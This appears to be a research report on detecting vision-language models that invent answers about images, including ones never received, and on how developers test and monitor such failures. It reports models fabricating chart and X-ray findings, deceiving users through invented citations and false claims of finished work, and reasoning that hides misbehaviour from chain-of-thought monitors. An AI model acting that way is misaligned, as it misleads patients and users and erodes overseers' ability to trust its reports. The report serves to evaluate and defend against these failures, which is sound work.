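When a VLM writes a long description, each new word draws on the words it has already written as well as on the image. After writing "a table with plates and cups", it may add a bottle because bottles often appear in such sentences. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, turned this idea into the Prelim Attention Score, where "prelim" means the output so far. For an object mentioned at position *k*, the score is

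s(k) = (1/H) Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(k, j)

Aₕ(k, j) is the attention weight that head *h* gives to token *j* when it processes token *k*. H is the number of heads in the layer, and *j* runs over the output tokens before *k*. Each head's weights over all earlier tokens add up to 1, so the score is the average share of attention that goes to the model's own words. A score above a chosen threshold marks the object as a likely hallucination.

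The score was tested on descriptions of about 10,800 photographs by three models with 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra. A program labelled each mentioned object using the CHAIR method. When computed from only the model's first layer, the score had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.80 for a measure of attention to the image and 0.67 for the entropy of the model's word probabilities. Computing the score requires no extra run of the model, but storing the attention weights raised memory use from 16 to 18 gigabytes for LLaVA-1.5.

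Hoang-Xuan and colleagues also tried a more direct measure of image dependence. They replaced the image with each of a fixed set of other images, averaged the model's predictions, and compared that average with the prediction for the real image. This estimates how much information the image contributes to a single word. On COCO, the method takes 80 extra runs, one for each kind of object. The best version had an average AUROC of 0.82. They suggest that averaging over a limited set of images makes the estimate noisy.

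It is less clear that the score works because it measures attention to the model's own words. In the first layer on COCO, the average AUROC was 0.848 for attention to the output so far, 0.847 for attention to the user's instructions, and 0.835 for attention to the marker that begins the text. Because attention weights add up to 1, a rise in one share lowers the others, so these scores may all measure much the same thing.

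One possible explanation is the position of the word. If 600 image and instruction tokens come before the output and attention is spread evenly, the tenth output token gives 1.5% of its attention to earlier output, and the 200th gives 25%. If invented objects tend to come late in a description, the score would detect them even if attention played no part in causing them. A baseline that uses position alone would be an easy check, but none of the five in the main comparison does this.

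Even a true difference in attention may not show what caused the answer. In later layers, the vectors for earlier words contain information from the image, so a model can use the image indirectly by attending to its own words.

The score also cannot assess the shortest answers. If the model's first token is "Yes", there is no earlier output, so the score is zero, its safest value, whether or not the model received an X-ray. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues leave question answering, attributes and relations to future work. The laboratory's news release, in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Seeing Or Guessing?* (2026), describes a tool that "works with major existing vision-language models" and could eventually support checks in medical imaging. The results so far are for invented objects in photographs, so they are not evidence that the tool would work in medical imaging.

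### Uncertainty and agreement

Other monitors look for signs that the model is unsure. One common measure, semantic entropy, requires only the ability to ask the same question several times. The tester groups the sampled answers by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

where p_c is the share of answers with meaning *c*. If ten answers all place the pneumonia in the lower right lung, H is 0. If five say left and five say right, it is 0.69. A related method rephrases the question and checks whether the answers still agree.

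Miah and colleagues compared such methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The task was to distinguish questions with the right image from questions with an unrelated one:

| Signal | Answers generated per question | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across rephrased questions | 4 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 11 | 0.61 |
| Entropy based on wording | 11 | 0.64 |
| Agreement between two prompts | 2 | 0.64 |
| The model's own judgement of whether the image fits | 1 | 0.82 |

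The methods covered slightly different inputs, and the last two also included blank images, so small differences between them mean little. But the methods that repeated the question many times did only slightly better than guessing. Miah and colleagues explain that the fault lies in the input, so the generated text can't reveal evidence that was never there. A model that fills in a typical X-ray from its language prior can describe the same one every time, so its answers look as certain as answers based on the film. Conversely, a model that reads a blurred film carefully may give varied answers that are all grounded.

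These methods were designed mainly to find wrong answers, which is a different task from finding unsuitable images. In the tests above, they did not find wrong answers well either. On two of Ashok and colleagues' datasets, perplexity was only slightly better than always predicting the more common outcome, and on the handwritten digits it was much worse.

Asking the model whether the image fits works better, but mainly for strong models. When Miah and colleagues required a label (related, unrelated or blank) along with the answer, Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 88.7% of the labels right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 87.8%. With an ordinary prompt, the same two models had answered 98% and 76% of the invalid inputs as if nothing were wrong. They could often recognise an unsuitable image but usually did not mention it unless asked. BLIP2, an older model, labelled every image as related. Phi-3.5-Vision let few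 mirages through, but only because it labelled nearly everything as unrelated, and its accuracy was 47.7%.

### Running the question again without the image

A more direct check is to run each question again without its image and compare the answers. Asadi and colleagues propose this as a safeguard for finished products, and some of them built it into MARCUS, a system for interpreting heart traces, ultrasound and MRI. AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026), the project's documentation, describes three steps:

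1. Rephrase the question three times, send each version with the image, and check whether the answers agree.
2. Send the question without the image, and flag the answer if the model is similarly confident.
3. Calculate a confidence score from the agreement between the rephrased versions and the difference between the answers with and without the image. If the score is low, refuse or add a warning.

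This requires no access to the model's internals, but it takes at least four runs per question. AshleyLab reports a mirage rate of 0% for MARCUS, against about 38% for GPT-5 Thinking and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Asadi and colleagues, the separate models inside MARCUS produce mirages at rates comparable to frontier models, so the improvement comes from the checks around them.

A rate of 0% is less surprising when the image is missing, because both kinds of run then receive the same input. Their answers will be similar, and the system is designed to refuse when they are. An ordinary file check could catch a failed upload without running the model. The comparison would be more valuable for images that the model receives but ignores, where the developer also needs to know how many good answers it blocks. AshleyLab's summary of results gives accuracy and mirage rates but no false abstention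 rate.

That number could be high, because a correct reading of an ordinary film often matches what the model would have guessed. In Lotfinia and colleagues' tests, a monitor that withheld every unchanged answer would have blocked nearly two thirds of Qwen3-VL-32B's correct answers, including some that depended on the film.

Comparing probabilities gives finer scores but has the same bias. Ahmed and colleagues use the evidence advantage, log p₁ − log p₀, where p₁ and p₀ are the answer's probabilities with and without the image. Since p₁ can't exceed 1, the advantage can't exceed −log p₀. A monitor with a threshold of 0.2 would therefore favour surprising findings over expected ones, because it would reject every answer whose probability without the image is above 0.82, however well the model had used the film.

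The comparison would also pass a careful reading of another patient's film, because that film did change the answer.

### Checking whether the image fits the question

Wrong images call for a different check, and Miah and colleagues designed one that doesn't examine the VLM at all. It uses CLIP, which places images and text in a shared space where related pairs are close together. Their method, TC-LIA, works as follows:

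1. At each layer of CLIP's image encoder, convert every patch of the image into a vector in the shared space and measure its similarity to the question.
2. Average the ten most similar patches in each layer.
3. Calculate three numbers from these averages: their mean over the later half of the layers ("late"), the increase from the earlier half ("gain"), and the trend across layers ("slope").
4. Combine them with the similarity between the question and the finished representation of the whole image ("final"):

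score = 0.50 · final + 0.25 · late + 0.15 · gain + 0.10 · slope

The method assumes that if an image contains what the question asks about, some patches should become steadily more similar to the question in deeper layers. Inputs with a low score don't reach the VLM. The weights are fixed, so the method requires no training. In the full system, these checks and the final classifier add about 6.5% to the normal answer time.

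With a separate check for blank images, TC-LIA sorted 83.5% of inputs correctly into related, unrelated and blank. It wrongly passed 7.5% of all inputs, which is 10% of the invalid ones. The remaining errors, 9% of all inputs, were probably mostly valid images that it rejected, since it almost never missed a blank image. Valid images made up a quarter of the test, so the false abstention rate could be as high as 36%.

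Adding the VLM's own judgement and a trained classifier improved the results. The best version got 88.4% of inputs right and passed 8.5% of invalid ones, and its false abstention rate could be up to 21% by the same calculation. Miah and colleagues also tried accepting only the 80% of decisions in which the classifier was most confident. This lowered the mirage rate (apparently measured as a share of released answers) from 24–28% to 13–17%, but the system then answered only 50–63% of the valid questions.

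Following the question through CLIP's layers seems to add little. Without the check for blank images, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.81 for distinguishing related from unrelated images, while the final similarity alone had 0.82. The same similarity computed with another encoder, SigLIP, had 0.87. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that TC-LIA is not the best single signal.

Its main advantage is that it can work with any VLM, including closed ones. When Miah and colleagues trained the full classifier on labels from InternVL2-8B and applied it to 13 other models, its average accuracy was 85.3%, compared with 86.0% when they trained it separately for each model. This is much better evidence of transfer between models than exists for the probes, which must be retrained for every model.

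However, the method checks only whether an image is relevant. In the X-ray example from the start of this report, the invented pacemaker, the wrong lung and the answer from the language prior all occurred with the correct film, so TC-LIA should miss all three errors. It should catch a scanned invoice but may miss another patient's film. When chest X-ray questions were paired with other chest X-rays, its AUROC was 0.497, no better than guessing.

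### Thresholds on new data

A monitor can rank answers equally well in two fields and still need a different threshold for each. Suppose the relevance scores of valid photographs follow a bell curve, and a developer sets the threshold to reject the lowest 5%. If the scores of valid X-rays have the same spread but average one standard deviation lower, the same threshold will reject 26% of them. If unsuitable X-rays score higher than unsuitable photographs, more of the unsuitable X-rays will also pass.

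Miah and colleagues tested this kind of change by leaving one field at a time out of the training data. When they left out ReXVQA, the chest X-ray benchmark, accuracy fell to 73.4% and the mirage rate rose to 24.4% of all inputs, or about a third of the invalid ones. If a hospital bought the system based on its average result, the system would let through about four times as many unsuitable images as the hospital expected.

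Developers can correct this by setting the threshold on labelled examples from the field where the product will run, but small samples give imprecise thresholds. Each field contributes 100 valid images to Miah and colleagues' training set. With a sample of that size, a threshold that rejects the five lowest-scoring images could reject anywhere from about 2% to 10% of valid images in the field. The labels can also be wrong. If a developer labels answers by whether they changed when the image was removed, a better threshold will only reproduce that rule more precisely, including its mistakes about answers that the model read correctly from the image but would also have guessed without it.

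## What developers test before release and what is seen in use

Most of the tests described so far come from researchers who study models after release. Developers describe their own pre-release tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. In 2025, OpenAI's cards included both an image-removal test and estimates of how often the same models deceived users in real conversations. With GPT-5.2, the two measures moved in opposite directions.

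### The CharXiv test

CharXiv is a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. OpenAI removed all the images and measured how often a model answered anyway instead of pointing out that the chart was missing. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, answered 87% of the time, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 answered 9% of the time.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this situation by removing important content, such as images, from users' requests and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not do the task. The 9% therefore shows that the training worked on the kind of case it covered. It is weaker evidence about how the model handles blank images or another patient's X-ray, because training on one kind of invalid input may not carry over to others. Ahmed and colleagues found this when they trained a model to decline only black images.

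The figure also covers only part of the product. GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a system of several models, and a faster model without the long reasoning step answered most questions. OpenAI did not publish a missing-image result for that model.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, describes a test in which some prompts had strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", and others had lenient ones.

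| Model | Card | All prompts | Strict rules | Lenient rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | August 2025 | 87% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 9% | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | December 2025 | – | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 was more likely than earlier models to invent answers when images were missing. It later found that this was "partly driven" by strict output rules in the prompts. When a prompt demanded an integer and the chart was missing, the model followed the format instruction instead of declining to answer.

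The format cannot explain the whole increase, because the rate still rose by 20 percentage points under lenient rules. Under strict rules it rose by 54.5 points, so if the two groups of questions were otherwise similar, more than a third of that increase had some other cause. OpenAI does not suggest what that cause was. The card doesn't give the number of questions, but a 20-point difference would be statistically significant with only about 50 in each group.

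Strict formats affect only some models in this way. GPT-5.1 had almost the same rate under both sets of rules, but Ahmed and colleagues found the effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B when they told it to answer directly.

Ordinary software often sends prompts like the strict ones, although they could be called unfair because a model that may only output an integer has no permitted way to report a missing chart. A program that reads invoices might ask for the total as a number and copy the reply into a payment system, where nobody would see that the invoice was missing. A developer could add a permitted reply such as "no image" and measure how far the rate falls. GPT-5.2's 54% under lenient rules suggests that it would not fall to zero.

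The rate in the table also rises from 9% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1, before GPT-5.2 existed, and OpenAI does not discuss this increase. A change in the prompts or the scoring could explain some or all of it. The August card counts responses "classified as deceptive", while the December card describes counting attempts to answer, and the December table doesn't include GPT-5.

### Why deception fell in real traffic

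The December card also reports that deception in real conversations fell from 7.7% of GPT-5.1's responses to 1.6% of GPT-5.2's. These figures come from A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Before the release, OpenAI ran monitors over large samples of this traffic to look for deception in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

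The card gives results for several other tests of deception as well:

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had led to deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Web questions with a broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding tasks designed to be impossible | 17.6% | 25.6% |

GPT-5.2 did better on real traffic and on prompts that resembled it, but about the same or worse on staged tests, where OpenAI withheld something the model needed or gave it an impossible task.

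The simplest explanation is that missing images are probably rare in real traffic. If they occur in one request in 1,000 and every invented answer counts as deception, a rise in the answering rate from 34.3% to 88.8% would add only about 0.05 percentage points to the overall deception rate, which fell by 6.1 points. Missing images would have to make up about 11% of all requests to cancel out that fall.

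The traffic figure also combines many behaviours that have nothing to do with images. OpenAI's categories include inventing citations, misreporting what a tool returned, and claiming to work in the background. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) also mentions that earlier research found GPT-5.1 using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. If the monitors counted this behaviour and GPT-5.2 did it less, the rate could fall without any change in how the model handled images.

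The monitors may also miss what Asadi and colleagues call mirages, in which a model's reasoning describes an image that the user never attached. OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. If the reasoning contains "I can't see the chart, but I have to give an integer" and the answer is "40", a monitor can detect the mismatch. In a mirage, the reasoning might describe a chart that peaks at 40, which agrees with the answer, so a monitor would have to check whether the user had attached an image. OpenAI has not published how often each case occurred in the CharXiv test.

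The monitors' accuracy is also uncertain. For the GPT-5 release, OpenAI tested its monitor on an internal set of conversations and found that 81% of its alarms were correct and that it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. If half the conversations in that set were deceptive, the monitor must have wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest ones. Yet it flagged only 2.1% of all GPT-5 responses in real traffic. So either the internal set contained few deceptive conversations, or its honest ones were unusually easy to mistake for deceptive ones. Either way, the 81% does not show what share of the alarms in real traffic were correct.

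In a second comparison, from the GPT-5 card, the missing-image rate fell by nearly 90% from o3 to GPT-5, while the share of responses flagged in traffic fell by a little more than half, from 4.8% to 2.1%. Both measures fell this time, but by such different amounts that a developer cannot infer one from the other.

### After GPT-5.2

The missing-image test does not appear in the safety and alignment sections of OpenAI's later cards for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI does not explain the change and may still run the test internally. The last published result showed a sharp deterioration, and these cards do not show whether OpenAI corrected it.

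For GPT-5.4, OpenAI began to estimate deception by simulating the model's release. The method has three steps:

1. Take a sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove details that identify the users.
2. Delete the last answer in each conversation and have the new model write a replacement.
3. Have another model label the replacements for various kinds of misbehaviour.

This lets OpenAI estimate, before release, how often a model will misbehave. OpenAI described the first results mainly as a check for large deteriorations. The same card reports that GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, and OpenAI lists this as a weakness in cases where information may be missing. But HealthBench scores the advice in a conversation, so this finding does not show how the model would respond to an X-ray that failed to upload.

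OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports mixed results from the same method. The rate of invented facts appeared to rise, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details was causing false alarms. It also warned that its estimates were probably biased, because the same model misbehaved at different rates in simulated and real answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the simulation excludes "multi-modal conversations", such as those with images. This exclusion appears in the section on disallowed content, which the card refers back to for its method of measuring deception. Its forecasts of a 10% fall in concealed uncertainty and a fall of about 30% in false claims to have completed work do not cover answers about images. Sampling more text conversations would not extend the 3/n bound to multi-modal ones, because the sample excludes them.

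Failed uploads might be an exception. If a user's X-ray never reached the system, the record could look like an ordinary text conversation and stay in the sample. The simulation would include real missing-image cases, and a label such as "fabricated facts" could cover some of the invented answers. But OpenAI does not report these cases separately, and the sample would still exclude missed or misread details in real images.

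OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two staged tests of deception. One uses coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports about the work. The other asks the model a question that would normally require a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and checks whether the final answer mentions that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous generation's main model, failed the search test ten times as often as Astra.

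The search test is the closer of the two to a missing-image test, because both require the model to report that it lacks something it needs. But the results for GPT-5.2 show that one cannot replace the other. Its failure rate with a broken browsing tool barely changed from GPT-5.1's, while its failure rate with missing images rose sharply. A failed search also often returns an error message, while a missing attachment may not produce one.

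In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Astra invented visual details when it received no image. This is some outside evidence that the behaviour had not disappeared, but one example does not show how often it occurs.

Monitoring may also become less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. Most of the evidence came from tests in which the model was told to evade the monitor, so it does not show that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary use. But a developer that relies on the chain of thought to find invented answers would have less evidence to work with.

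### What the other image tests measure

All these cards from GPT-5 onwards have a section on images, but it covers a different risk. OpenAI gives the model harmful requests that combine text with an image and counts the responses that do not break its content policies. The categories include hate, extremism and self-harm.

GPT-5.2's reasoning version scored between 94% and 100% in every category of this image-safety test, but it also answered 88.8% of the strict chart questions without the charts. The safety test only measures whether a model produces disallowed content, and a made-up chart value is not disallowed. All four faulty answers in the X-ray example would pass it. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

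The hallucination tests in the system cards come closer to testing grounding, but they check whether answers are factually correct, not whether they are based on the image. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a test in which another model with web access looked for factual errors in responses to three sets of prompts, including difficult medical, legal and financial ones. Web access helps the checker verify a drug's side effects, but not what a particular patient's X-ray shows. Even if the checker had the X-ray, it would pass a correct answer that the model had produced from its language prior without using the image.

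More recent cards use conversations in which users had reported a factual error, so the test focuses on mistakes that people noticed. Someone whose X-ray failed to upload may have no reason to doubt a plausible report about it. Such a set therefore probably underrepresents mirages, especially the most convincing ones.

The cards' assessments of biological risk also include a test of visual ability, which combines text and images in 350 questions about problems in virology experiments. In OpenAI's comparison, human experts had a median score of 22.1%, and GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, scored 50.6%. The published results do not include a run without the images, so they do not show how much of the score depends on them.

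OpenAI's cards don't show what other developers test. Anthropic tests for what it calls "input hallucination", which raises the same question of which inputs are missing. A model could learn to report a missing text file and still describe a missing photograph, so a combined score would be of little use without a separate figure for images. Independent tests give some idea of how other companies' models behave, and Phantom-0 found high mirage rates for models from Google and Anthropic as well.

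### Whether test results predict failures in use

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares simulated rates of misbehaviour with the actual rates after release for four models in the GPT-5 series. The researchers made their predictions for GPT-5.4 before they saw the outcomes. They applied the method to the other three afterwards, which is weaker evidence because they could have adjusted it to fit the known outcomes.

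The simulations predicted the rates better than methods based on difficult real conversations, which have the same limitation as other hand-picked tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the simulations correctly predicted 92% of the trends in error rates. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many rates rose and how many fell, because if most moved in the same direction, always guessing that direction could also do well.

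Predicting the size of a rate is harder than predicting whether it will rise or fall. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the result with GPT-5.5's real traffic. For deception and similar behaviour, the typical error was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 20 in 100,000, such an error would give an estimate of about 13 or 30. OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the method.

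OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents simulation as a complement to targeted tests and red-teaming, where testers deliberately try to make a model fail. The missing-image results support that combination. The CharXiv test found a serious weakness that the overall traffic rate did not reveal, but it could not show how many users the weakness would affect. That requires a second number:

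rate in use = share of requests with a missing image × share of those that the model answers anyway

If a service loses one image in 1,000 and its model answers 54% of the requests with missing images, it would give 54 invented answers per 100,000 requests. If it loses one in 50, it would give 1,080. The CharXiv test estimates only how often the model answers when the image is missing, and only for short questions about charts. How often images are lost depends on the product, and OpenAI's cards do not report it.

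The studies of simulation therefore do not show whether CharXiv, Phantom-0 or POPE scores predict grounding failures in use. To find out, a developer would have to run these tests on several models before release and then measure the models' failures on users' images. The second step is difficult because someone has to compare a sample of answers with what the system received, since a monitor that checks only the text would miss a confident description of the wrong film.

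Evidence of failures in deployed products is also limited. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI acknowledges that earlier models invented answers when a user asked about an unavailable image. It lists this among the areas where it had seen particularly marked problems but does not report how many users were affected. Asadi and colleagues also produced mirages through companies' ordinary chat interfaces, which shows that the failure can reach users, but their tests do not measure how often it happens by accident.

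A small number of documented cases would not prove that the failures are rare. The user may not know that an upload failed, and the company may record only that the model gave an answer. Even if the user finds a mistake, it can look like an ordinary misreading. A mirage that happens to be correct would pass a later comparison with the film.

### Conditions that the release tests leave out

Product use creates conditions that tests do not reproduce by deleting the image from a question. The table compares some of these conditions with the tests in the safety and alignment sections of OpenAI's cards and with the research described earlier.

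| Condition of use | Closest test in OpenAI's cards | Closest research test |
|---|---|---|
| The upload fails and no image arrives | CharXiv without images, last reported for GPT-5.2 | Phantom-0 |
| The software sends a blank placeholder or another patient's film | None | Ahmed and colleagues' four-image test |
| The user sends several images and the model uses the wrong one | None | Questions about two images in VLTest, which do not isolate this error |
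| The answer is on one page of a long document | None | CiteVQA |
| One AI agent passes an image, or a description of it, to another | Coding tasks and a broken search tool, which test other handoffs | None of the tests described earlier |

When a prompt includes several images, a test that removes them all can easily miss a grounding failure. Suppose a doctor uploads last year's X-ray and this year's and asks whether the pneumonia has cleared. A model that reads only the older X-ray will report pneumonia even if it has cleared. Removing both X-rays would change the answer, even though the model ignored the newer one. To catch this failure, a tester would have to swap the two X-rays, or replace them one at a time, and check whether the answer changes as it should.

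Long documents raise a similar problem because software may drop pages or reduce their resolution before the model receives them. Lower resolution sharply reduced Qwen3-VL-235B's scores on CiteVQA. A developer who tests with full-quality pages will miss this effect if the finished product sends lower-resolution ones.

When one agent passes its output to another, the second can treat an invented observation as evidence. For example, one agent might read an X-ray and write a summary, which a second agent uses to draft a letter to the patient. If the X-ray never reaches the first agent and it invents findings, the second still receives a normal-looking summary. Testing the second agent alone cannot expose the error, because that agent never receives an image. The developer has to remove the X-ray at the start and check whether the final letter mentions that it is missing.

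The prompt also differs between tests and products. All of OpenAI's own products include an instruction meant to prevent this kind of behaviour, but OpenAI ran Astra's deception tests without it. ChatGPT may therefore do better than the published results suggest. A hospital that builds its own software on the model would not automatically get that instruction, and its prompts might make the behaviour more likely, for instance by stating that a film is attached or requiring a one-word diagnosis.
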